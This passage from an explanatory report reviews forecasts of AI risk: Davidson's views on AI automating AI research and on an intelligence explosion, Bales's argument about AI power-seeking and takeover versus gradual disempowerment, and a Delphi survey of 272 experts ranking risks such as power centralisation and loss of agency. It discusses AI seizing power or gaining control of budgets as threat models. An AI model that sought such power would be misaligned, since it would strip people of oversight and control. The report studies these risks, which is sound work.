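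Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to. He is less sure that this would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it is far more capable than people, and calls one "far from inevitable". Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a shortage of it could still slow AI's self-improvement, even though it hasn't prevented a twofold speed-up.

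Bales guesses that AI won't seek power without limit, partly because he expects people to act against the danger. His conclusion is reassuring about a takeover but much less so about gradual disempowerment. A willing parliament could already give control of the budget to a system that lacks the enormous power needed to seize it. This becomes more tempting as AI improves, and systems far weaker than the ones Bales has in mind might be good enough to tempt people.

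### What experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their own ratings. One of the risks is the loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers both people delegating important decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce people's control.

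Loss of agency wasn't among the five risks that experts rated most severe. Those were dangerous AI capabilities, reckless competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, false information, and power centralisation, meaning that the people who control advanced AI gain too much power. The researchers also asked the experts to estimate the risks if governments and companies adopted pragmatic safeguards. On average, the experts still gave every risk a more than 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Only five risks exceeded 10%, including power centralisation, while loss of agency was between 5% and 10%. The ranking fits Davidson's view that a few people gaining control over everyone else is the more pressing danger.

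The estimate for loss of agency includes events far less severe than humanity losing control of its future, because "catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. A severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their averages summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. People who specialise in AI risk may also be more worried than other experts, but they answered before most of the advances of 2026, and Todd's scores suggest that even experts expected too little progress.

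The experts thought AI users and the general public were most vulnerable to these risks, but developers, governments and regulators were most responsible for dealing with them. Companies have published little about what they are doing. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found almost none that acknowledged power centralisation as a risk. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged no AI risk. A company can manage a risk without mentioning it in public, but its employees and customers then have no way to tell.
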